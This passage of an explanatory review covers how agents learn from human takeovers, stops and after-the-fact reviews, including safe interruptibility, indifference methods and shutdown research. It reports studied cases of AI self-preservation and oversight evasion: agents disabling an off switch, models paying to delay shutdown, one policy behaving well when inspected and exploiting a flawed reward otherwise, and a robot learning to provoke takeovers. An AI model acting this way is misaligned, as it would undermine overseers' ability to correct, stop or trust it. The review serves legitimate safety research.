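People may take over late because they are distracted, don't notice small errors until these add up, or wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model then learns the wrong thing. If an expert takes the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment. It doesn't learn to stay on the road, because the record has no correct action for the moment when it began to drift, so it will drift again and need another takeover.

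In their model, the expert has a private sense of how costly each action is, c\*, and steps in when the total over a window of recent steps exceeds a threshold α:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Here t is the current step and w is how many steps back the expert looks. An attentive expert has a low threshold and a distracted one a high threshold. Suppose w is 30, so the sum covers 31 steps, and each step of a drift has a cost of 0.1. An expert with a threshold of 1 takes over at the 11th step of the drift, and one with a threshold of 3 takes over at the 31st. If each step has a cost of only 0.05, the total never exceeds 1.55, so the second expert never takes over. A single action with a cost of 4 would make both take over immediately.

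A long delay also makes it harder to find the fault, because the window contains harmless actions as well as bad ones. Zhu and colleagues tried EIL with a 30-step window, treating every action in it as bad, and it worked poorly. Their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), compares whole stretches of behaviour instead.

If an expert with a threshold of 3 took over, the stretch before the takeover must have had a cost above 3. If an expert with a threshold of 1 left another stretch alone, its cost was at most 1, so the first stretch was worse. But a stretch that an expert with a threshold of 3 left alone could have any cost up to 3, so LfDI doesn't compare it with a stretch that led to a takeover at a threshold of 1. How much approval the program can infer when an expert doesn't step in depends on how closely the expert was watching.

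LfDI fits a cost function to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. To keep the costs realistic, it also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the function to predict the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the expert where the expert acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere. So the car can learn to avoid the first drift, even though nobody showed it what to do there.

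The comparisons require a rough estimate of how late each takeover was, so the experts report this afterwards on a four-point scale. A 1 means a minor mistake, 2 a serious one (for example, one that would cause a crash within ten steps), 3 an emergency, and 4 that the expert took over too late. LfDI therefore combines feedback in the moment, the takeover, with an after-the-fact judgement of its timing, and an expert who reports a 4 makes that judgement already knowing how the run ended.

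Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human experts in three simple traffic simulations. They asked the experts to tolerate more errors as the cars improved, so some of the delay in taking over was deliberate, but the experts also reacted late without meaning to. The table shows how often a run ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
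|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Takeovers plus comparisons of recorded clips | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, cars trained with LfDI also drove slightly slower but travelled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. EIL failed there because it treats actions far from any takeover as good, even though some of them are bad when experts react late. At the intersection, the difference between LfDI and HG-DAgger was barely larger than the variation between results, and both completed about half of the turns. Other cars often blocked the road, so even an expert couldn't always get through.

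When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' reports with the thresholds they had asked the experts to follow, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. The comparisons of recorded clips in the third row were also feedback after the fact. There were at least as many comparisons as takeovers, but they hardly improved on HG-DAgger on the highway. Knowing how late a takeover came helped more there than separate judgements about which clip was better.

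To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data, using a scripted expert whose delay they could control. With long delays, the humanoid earned about a fifth less reward than with short ones, and its runs ended early about three times as often.

### When the correction itself is poor

Teegavarapu and colleagues examined when people step in and how good their corrections are. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. This produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate robot policy for each task until it performed well, then used its value estimates as a reference.

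The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, on average, as its actions at other times. But people tended to step in after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had fallen for a while. The study's procedure may have encouraged this, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

A simple model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in data it hadn't seen, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the latest action. But only 17.5% of the moments the stalled-progress model flagged were takeovers, so much of people's timing remained unexplained.

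The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps the task would take after it by the number it would take after the best available action. Corrections scored 3.16 on average, and ordinary demonstrations scored 1.91. If the best action would lead to success in 20 steps, an action with a score of 3.16 would lead to success in about 63. In 30% of takeovers, the person moved the robot further from success. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

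Some of this may be a difference in strategy. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot has learned to grasp it from the right. The reference policy may undervalue an approach it doesn't use. But copying both strategies can still harm the robot's performance, even if each is good.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions worth exploring. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward for every step under human control, which makes the robot more likely to try what the person did. But reinforcement learning also credits earlier actions for later rewards, so a robot that gets a bonus whenever someone takes over may learn to make the mistakes that provoke takeovers.

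Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and finishing the task earns 1. A good action leads to success eight steps later, so it is worth 0.43 (0.9⁸). A fumble delays success by four steps, so it is worth 0.28 (0.9¹²). Now suppose the fumble makes a person take over for one step, which earns a bonus of 0.5. Discounted by one step, the bonus adds 0.45 to the value of the fumble. The total is 0.73, which is more than the good action's 0.43, so the robot would learn to fumble.

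Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates, or critics. The task critic ignores the bonus, while the optimistic critic includes it for the current step only:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here r is the task's reward, b is the bonus, which is 0 unless a person is in control, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Both critics use the task critic to value what comes next. The correction gets its bonus of 0.5, but the fumble before it is still worth 0.28 and the good action is still worth 0.43. The policy follows the optimistic critic, and the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

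In a small grid world, a version with a single critic spread the bonus to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. On simulated robot tasks, the single-critic version failed with large bonuses, while Q-OIL's results barely changed as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5. Some of the bonus can still spread because a neural network also raises its estimates for similar situations.

When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL had the highest success rates. HG-DAgger made some progress, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. But HG-DAgger was competitive in simulations with a perfect expert, so the advantage of treating corrections as suggestions depends on how flawed the corrections are.

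Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none when it was trained without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 without the bonus. People also controlled the robot for less of the training with Q-OIL, 18% of steps instead of 25% on the bottle task and 11% instead of 24% on the coffee bean task.

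### What the moment of a takeover reveals about the goal

A robot could respond to a takeover sooner if it could work out what the person wants before they finish. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether knowing when a person steps in helps with this. They used data from an earlier study in which 120 participants supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes of matching colours. Participants could grab and move the arm at any time, and did so in 3,585 cases. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

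Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would step in, given the robot's path and its goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from when people stepped in. Suppose people had a 20% chance of grabbing the arm at a given moment if the red hole were the goal, but only a 5% chance if it were the blue one. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a grab at that moment makes red 80% likely.

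When the model was given only where a person grabbed the arm and which way they started to push it, adding the timing improved its predictions of the goal. This held for corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path, but when the data also included corrections at the very end, timing made the predictions worse. Timing also added nothing once the model was given where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

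Like Teegavarapu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that people's decisions to step in depend on the robot's recent behaviour, not just its current position. But the two 2026 studies of timing disagree about how trust affects when people step in. Zhu and colleagues assumed that people react later as a robot improves. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people stepped in earlier with robots that seemed more competent, sometimes when no correction was necessary. If so, a program that treats every takeover as evidence of a mistake would count mistakes that a competent robot had not made.

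## What does a model learn from being stopped?

A stop teaches a model less than a takeover does. When the coding agent proposes to delete the file at step 7, it could instead search for uses of the file, move it to an archive folder, ask the developer or leave it alone. A developer who takes over and leaves the file alone picks one of these five options, while one who only blocks the deletion leaves four open. If the developer halts the whole run, the record also lacks steps 8 to 20, so the agent never receives the reward that would have followed.

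The training program has to put some number in place of that missing reward, and the number largely decides what the stop teaches.

### Three ways to record a stop

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. If it carries on indefinitely, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Now a person stops it just after a step. Many programs calculate a new target y for the value of that step as follows:

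$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has truly ended} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the step's reward and v(s′) is the program's current estimate of what the next situation is worth. If the program logs the stop as the true end of the task, the step is worth 1. If it logs the stop as a cut-off, it adds the discounted estimate of what would have come next, and the step is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as if nobody had intervened.

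*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends estimating the reward the rest of a run would have earned, and counting it, whenever something outside the task ends the run early. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way on 200-step runs learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When a 300-step limit was instead part of the task and the robot could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. A standard software interface for reinforcement learning, described in *Gymnasium* (2024), has separate signals for outside interruptions and endings that are part of the task, and *rl-triton* (2026) applies the same rule in newer software.

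Logging a stop as a true end lowers the value of the stopped step and of other steps that nobody objected to. If a person stops the agent after a random one in ten steps, the value of carrying on falls from 10 to about 5.3. The effect reverses if the agent loses 1 per step, for example because the designers want it to hurry. Carrying on is then worth −10 and a stop is worth −1, so the agent does better by provoking stops. The opposite happens in a positive circuit, where praise keeps an agent from finishing.

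Logging a stop as a cut-off removes both incentives, but the model then learns nothing from the developer's objection, because the deletion at step 7 gets the same value as any other step. A designer could add a penalty for the refused action, much as some methods treat a takeover as negative reward. But if the penalty applies only when somebody steps in, the agent can avoid it by deleting files while nobody is watching. A reward model fitted partly to stops could penalise such deletions in every run, whether or not anyone is watching.

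The program could also discard the stopped run. The agent then learns nothing from it, and the remaining runs are a biased sample. In an example from the post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an agent chooses between two actions. Action b earns 1/2 on average. Action a earns 1/3 on average, because it sometimes leads to a good branch worth 2/3 and sometimes to a worse one. If a person stops every run that enters the worse branch and the program deletes those runs, every remaining run with action a earned 2/3. The agent therefore switches to action a, which makes it more likely to enter the branch where people have to stop it. The bias remains even if the person stops nearly all of these runs instead of all.

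### Safe interruptibility

People also stop agents for reasons other than mistakes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The designers want the robot to carry boxes, but the shutdowns make outdoor work less rewarding, so it may learn to stay inside. An agent that could disable its shutdown button might learn to do that instead.

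Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. The agent follows a substitute policy, such as standing still, and then returns to its own. Its chance of taking action a after history h is

$$\theta\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta\, I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here π is the agent's own policy and π^INT is the policy that replaces it during an interruption. I(h) is the chance that the history h triggers an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and θ is the chance that the agent then obeys.

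A policy is safely interruptible if it eventually chooses as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even as θ rises towards 1. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and for any substitute policy. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent achieves this depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep an estimate, Q, of the value of each action in each situation. They differ in how they value the next situation:

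$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning updates an action's value using the best available next action, even if the agent didn't take it, while Sarsa uses the one the agent took. Suppose each run of the warehouse task consists of one job, walking outside earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Under Q-learning, walking outside is always worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes out. Under Sarsa, it is worth 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, when the person makes the robot stand still. The average is 0.45, which is less than 0.6, so the robot stays inside.

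Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to calculate each update using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run this agent.

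The proofs require stops to fail some of the time during training, because an agent that always stops at the same place can't explore what lies beyond it. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring the button is one divided by the square root of the number of visits to a situation. After 100 visits, the agent would still ignore one press in ten, which is hard to accept if the button keeps a robot away from a cliff.

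The results also describe only how the agent eventually learns to behave, not how it behaves while learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can be made safe in the same way. They also left open how to handle scheduled stops, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. An agent should prepare for those, for instance by putting down what it is carrying, so it should not learn to act as if they will never happen.

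Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct, which is a more basic limit. This is reasonable for the warehouse robot, because rain doesn't make carrying boxes wrong. But the developer who stops the coding agent at step 7 wants it to learn not to propose the deletion, and a safely interruptible agent would go on proposing it.

### Compensating an agent for a stop

Safe interruptibility grew out of earlier work on indifference, a family of methods that adjust an agent's reward so that it neither gains nor loses from some event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward for when an agent's goal changes. This reward equals the future reward the agent expected without the change, minus the future reward it expects with the change.

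The paper's example is a robot that checks ages at the door of a concert venue and later serves drinks to people with wristbands. If it plans for both jobs at once, it gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks. If it gets a corrective reward when it changes jobs, that reward shrinks by the value of each extra drink it expects to sell. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, but it still serves everyone who has one.

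For a plain stop, the future reward with the change is zero, so the agent receives everything it expected to earn. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes the same idea as updating the agent as if it had received exactly its expected reward. A program does the same when it logs a stop as a cut-off. In the earlier example, it adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the last step's reward of 1.

If the program's estimate of the remaining reward is too high, the compensation makes being stopped worth more than carrying on, and if the estimate is too low, it makes being stopped worth less. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the stop button working. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes slightly beyond indifference in the related case of updates to an AI's goal. Its method lets the AI reject an update without penalty, rewards it as though it had rejected the update even when it accepts,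 and adds a small bonus for accepting.

### Which algorithms learn to avoid overrides?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis from interruptions to any case in which an agent's action differs from the one its policy chose. The standard model of a reinforcement learning task, a Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, the chances of moving between situations, rewards and a discount factor. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function:

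$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the agent carries out action a in situation s when its policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it proceed.

An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards situations where they are less likely, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by behaving well wherever the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms:

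- Q-learning ignores overrides, because it values the next situation by its best action.
- Virtual Sarsa also ignores them. It draws the next action from the agent's own policy, like Orseau and Armstrong's modified Sarsa.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually carried out. It learns to avoid situations where overrides will cost it reward later, but takes no account of an override of its current action.
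- Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most in total. They can find both ways of avoiding overrides, because only the total matters.

Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether they enter its calculation of value. Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following or about a different one, but Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

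Langlois and Everitt tested this in a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent loses 3.

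Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
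| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning keeps getting caught because it assigns the loss of 3 to aborting, the action the supervisor imposed, so its estimate for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3. Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake once it is in reality, but it also learns that choosing reality leads to an abort, so it chooses the simulation. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well when inspected and exploits the flaw otherwise. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices despite their low rewards, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

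An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides has a drawback, though, because it also ignores damage to the agent's own control unless the designers record that damage as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt used two small grid worlds to test whether agents would disable an off switch and whether they would drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes later actions erratic. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

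### Do these results apply to language models?

These proofs and experiments concern small agents after very long training. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table of values and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt's agents trained for 10 million steps on a task with three situations, and for 100 million steps on the small grids. A language model can't try every action in every conversation. Developers also usually train it with methods that adjust the policy directly, the type Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about.

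When those methods score a whole run and compare it with others, as in the shortcut Lambert describes, they reinforce whatever raises the total score. In this respect they are more like evolution strategies than Q-learning. A training program that gave stopped runs a low score would therefore probably teach a language model to avoid being stopped.

In the closest experiments on language models, answers are stopped by an automatic length limit rather than by a person. Developers set this limit during training and have to decide how to treat answers that reach it. *DAPO* (2025) reports that penalising these answers can punish sound reasoning for being long, and that excluding them made training more stable and improved results. But *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalties led to more concise answers without preventing later improvement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*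 (2025) also reports better results with penalties in the final training stage, where the limit was about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). The best treatment may therefore depend on whether the limit is tight enough to cut off good work.

*EasyPPO* (2026) shows how discarding runs can fail. It trains a policy alongside a critic, which predicts the reward for each task. When the program excluded cut-off answers from the training of both, the share of answers that hit the limit rose towards 100%. Suppose half of the answers finish with an average reward of 0.8, and the rest hit the limit and get 0. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8, so finished answers have an average advantage of zero and training does not encourage finishing. A critic trained on all the answers predicts 0.4, which gives finished answers an average advantage of +0.4. The most stable option was to train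 the critic on all the answers and exclude cut-off answers only from the policy's training.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that seven current models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of stop requests from people, depending on the set of tasks. Such tests measure how trained models behave, not what a model would learn from being stopped during training.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, note that many proposals for agents that accept shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's systems. They list three exceptions, including safe interruptibility and their own proposal, which trains an agent to have no preference about how long its run lasts. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and receives less reward for a run length it has already chosen often.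 Its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the program multiplies its reward by 0.9 for another long run and by 1.11 for a short one. Since the agent can't remember which length it chose before, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in that run.

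In a newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices of this kind. They then tested the models on 500 questions in which a model could accept lower scores to change its chances of an early shutdown. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. If it does nothing, it has a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of being shut down late with a score of 9, for an average of 6. If it spends time on delaying shutdown, the chances become 30% and 70%, but both scores fall by a point. The average rises to 6.5, so a model that only maximised its expected score would spend the time.

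Training roughly halved the average probability of paying: Qwen's dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was each model's most likely answer to more than half of the questions. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer to about 1% of them for Qwen and none for Llama. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and nobody stopped them in the middle of a task.

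Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical fixes for shutdown greatly reduce performance. In one training task, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An agent that chooses the length at random averages 3 instead of 4. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for the length it chose. They expect the loss to be smaller in real use, where an agent usually can't pick how long it will run. It would work as well as it could for whatever time it had, as if it could not affect when shutdown came.

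## Can a review of the finished run show where it went wrong?

When nobody takes over or stops the coding agent, its run leaves a complete record of 20 steps. But if the only feedback is a thumbs-down an hour later, the training program penalizes all 20 steps equally, discouraging the agent from opening the project folder at step 1 as strongly as from deleting the file at step 7.

Only other runs can separate the effect of deleting the file from that of opening the folder. Suppose the agent deletes the file in half of its runs. It passes the tests in 10% of those runs and 80% of the others, which is 45% overall. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average advantage is −0.35 for deleting the file and +0.35 for keeping it. The agent opens the folder in every run, so the average advantage of that step is 0.

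This takes many runs, because luck also affects the results. Suppose the agent reformats a comment in half of its runs, and the reformatting doesn't affect the tests. In eight runs, four with the reformatting and four without, the two pass rates will typically differ by about 35 percentage points by chance. In 800 runs, the difference will be about 3.5 points. If the agent always reformats the comment just before deleting the file, no number of runs can show which action caused the failures. And if every run fails, every run's score equals the average, so all the advantages are zero.

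### Replaying a step

The developer can test this more directly by going back to step 7, restoring the project as it was just before the deletion, and letting the agent continue several times with the file deleted and several times with it kept. The developer then compares the pass rates. Zhang shows that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the deletion's effect if both sets of runs start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. The result also depends on what the deletion is compared with, since deleting the file may look much worse than keeping it but only slightly worse than moving it to another folder.

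Giving the model the first six steps as text isn't enough, because the project's files and any running programs must also return to their earlier state. Some actions, such as sending an email, are impossible to undo.

Without a replay, even a careful reader of the record can get the answer backwards. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that also applies to the coding agent. Suppose half of a company's projects have a hidden setting that doesn't appear in the record. By coincidence, the agent deletes the file in exactly those projects and keeps it in the others, and every run passes. Two different situations would produce these same records. In the first, deleting the file is always safe, but keeping it would have broken the projects with the setting. In the second, keeping it is always safe, but deleting it would have broken the projects without the setting. Deleting the file everywhere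 would give a pass rate 50 percentage points higher than keeping it everywhere in the first situation, and 50 points lower in the second.

Replays also take a lot of computation, so many methods use estimates instead. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines comparisons of whole runs, which are coarse, with comparisons of single steps, which are finer but noisier. It sets the balance between the two at each step according to how unlikely the model's response was. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its own work during long runs and cites the turns it considers critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed runs of the same task, then gives some of them more weight in training. Other developers train reward models to grade each reasoning step.

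### What a choice between two clips leaves out

Shorter recordings leave fewer moments to search for the mistake. Before 2017, some researchers asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. They also tried single frames, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. People needed a while to understand what was happening even in a very short clip. For longer clips, judging time was roughly proportional to length, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

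A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. But new comparisons had to be collected as the agents changed. When comparisons were collected only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

A choice between clips doesn't show which step decided it, so a reward model can predict the choice correctly and still misjudge new clips. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a robot spends two steps reaching for a window handle, then grasps it and pulls. One reward model gives each of the four steps 0.5. Another gives the grasp 1.4 and the other three steps 0.2 each. Both totals are 2, so both models make the same prediction about this choice. But in a new clip where the robot spends four steps reaching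 for the handle and never grasps it, the first model gives a total of 2 and the second 0.8.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that when comparisons are scarce, the choice between such models is arbitrary. Their remedy is to estimate which moments best summarise the clip. They train a second model to predict what happens next from what has happened so far. This model has attention weights, which determine how much each earlier moment contributes to the prediction. Hindsight PRIOR treats these weights as each moment's share of the credit:

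$$r^{\text{target}}_t = \alpha_t \sum_k \hat r_k$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's current score for a step, and α is the step's share. If the shares in the window clip are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the targets are 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.2. The program trains the reward model to predict people's choices and to bring its scores closer to these targets. The targets add up to the same total as the current scores, so they only affect how the reward model divides that total among the steps.

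Verma and Metcalf tested this on nine simulated robot tasks. On the six robot-arm tasks, Hindsight PRIOR's success rate relative to a robot trained on the true reward averaged 0.66, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for four other methods. Dividing the total equally between steps worked about as well as using no targets. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% of the preferences reversed did better than the basic method with none reversed.

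However, a program made all the choices by adding up the task's true reward for each clip. Verma and Metcalf justify their method by arguing that people attend only to the moments they need for a judgement, but this program gave every moment its full weight. The results therefore show that the targets help the reward model learn, but not that attention weights match what people notice.

### Marking the moments in a recording

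A person reviewing a recording can also point to the moments when a run went well or badly. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this with agents in a virtual playhouse. One person gave instructions or asked questions for five minutes, and an agent that had learned by imitating people tried to respond. Other people later watched recordings from the agent's point of view and clicked on moments where it made clear progress or a clear mistake. For example, when the agent was told to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, a rater marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake.

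Raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per five-minute episode. Some recordings showed two people playing together. In others, a second person took over when the agent was failing, so raters could mark both the mistake and its correction.

The researchers didn't ask people to choose between two recordings because the conversations, rooms and tasks were too different to compare. Instead, they compared earlier and later moments of the same episode. If a rater marks progress between times t and t′, the model treats this as a preference for the later moment. Their "inter-temporal Bradley-Terry" model gives the probability of such a preference as

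$$P(t' \succ t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t}))}}$$

U is a score, or utility, for everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment. The program trained the model on pairs of moments with only positive or only negative marks between them. It also made artificial failures, for example by swapping an episode's instruction with one from another episode so that the agent's behaviour no longer matched the instruction.

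The reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

Suppose the utility is 0 before the agent picks up the tissue roll and 1.5 afterwards. The model then gives an 82% chance that a person prefers the later moment, and the agent earns a reward of 1.5 for picking up the roll. If it drops the roll and the utility returns to 0, it loses 1.5. So the agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, the way it could in a positive circuit. But this holds only if the utility returns to its earlier value each time, which isn't guaranteed because the utility depends on the whole history.

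The agent trained by imitation then practised with this reward. To give it tasks, the program replayed instructions from earlier episodes, so the person in the recording couldn't answer the agent's questions or react to what it did. When new people gave the trained agent instructions live, it succeeded 89% of the time, or about 93% as often as people in the same role. It did significantly better than the agent trained only by imitation and finished tasks sooner.

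The researchers also repeated the whole process on a tower-building task. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, rising to 57% after one round of marks and practice and 72% after a second. People succeeded 61% of the time.

A late review can therefore identify moments precisely enough to train an agent. Abramson and colleagues didn't compare these marks with live ratings or with one verdict per episode, so it isn't clear how much the precision contributed. They warn that raters may focus on what is easy to judge from a single step. For example, if raters usually mark removing a block from a tower as a mistake, the agent may become less likely to take apart a badly built tower, even when that is the only way to finish it. The method also weights every mark equally, so a small mistake counts as much as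 one that ruins the run.

### Adding a hint at the faulty step

Marking an error in a run shows where a language model went wrong but not what it should have done. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post by the code editor company Cursor, describes a way to provide both. Cursor's coding model can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in a run. If it calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and continues. One such error among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward.

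To correct the error, Cursor goes back to the faulty turn in the record and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The model then recalculates its probabilities for that turn. With the hint, the unavailable tool becomes less likely and a suitable one more likely. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint closer to these new ones, for that turn only. It also still uses the usual reward for the whole run.

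In the running example, a reviewer could add a hint just before step 7: "Check whether the program uses this file before deleting it." Suppose the hint reduces the probability of deletion from 70% to 10% and raises the probability of a search from 20% to 85%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards 10% and 85%. This correction does not penalize the sensible steps from 8 to 18, though they still share the run's low score.

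The reviewer doesn't have to demonstrate the right action, as they would in a takeover, because the model works it out from the hint. This works only if the model can act on the hint and the reviewer has found the turn where the run went wrong. A hint at step 19, where the tests fail, would teach the model nothing about the deletion.

Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as for tool errors, but it doesn't explain how it chooses the turns or who writes the hints, and it published no controlled comparison. Composer 2.5 did better than its predecessor on Cursor's benchmarks, but it also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks, so it isn't known how much of the improvement came from the hints.

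### Reviews that agents write themselves

People can't read every run, so several groups have asked agents to review their own. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reviews are useful on their own. After each coding task, the model wrote a short paragraph about an important decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson would apply again. They then trained the model to write that paragraph when given the record of the run. They never trained it directly on its actions, and it didn't see its old reviews when it started a new task.

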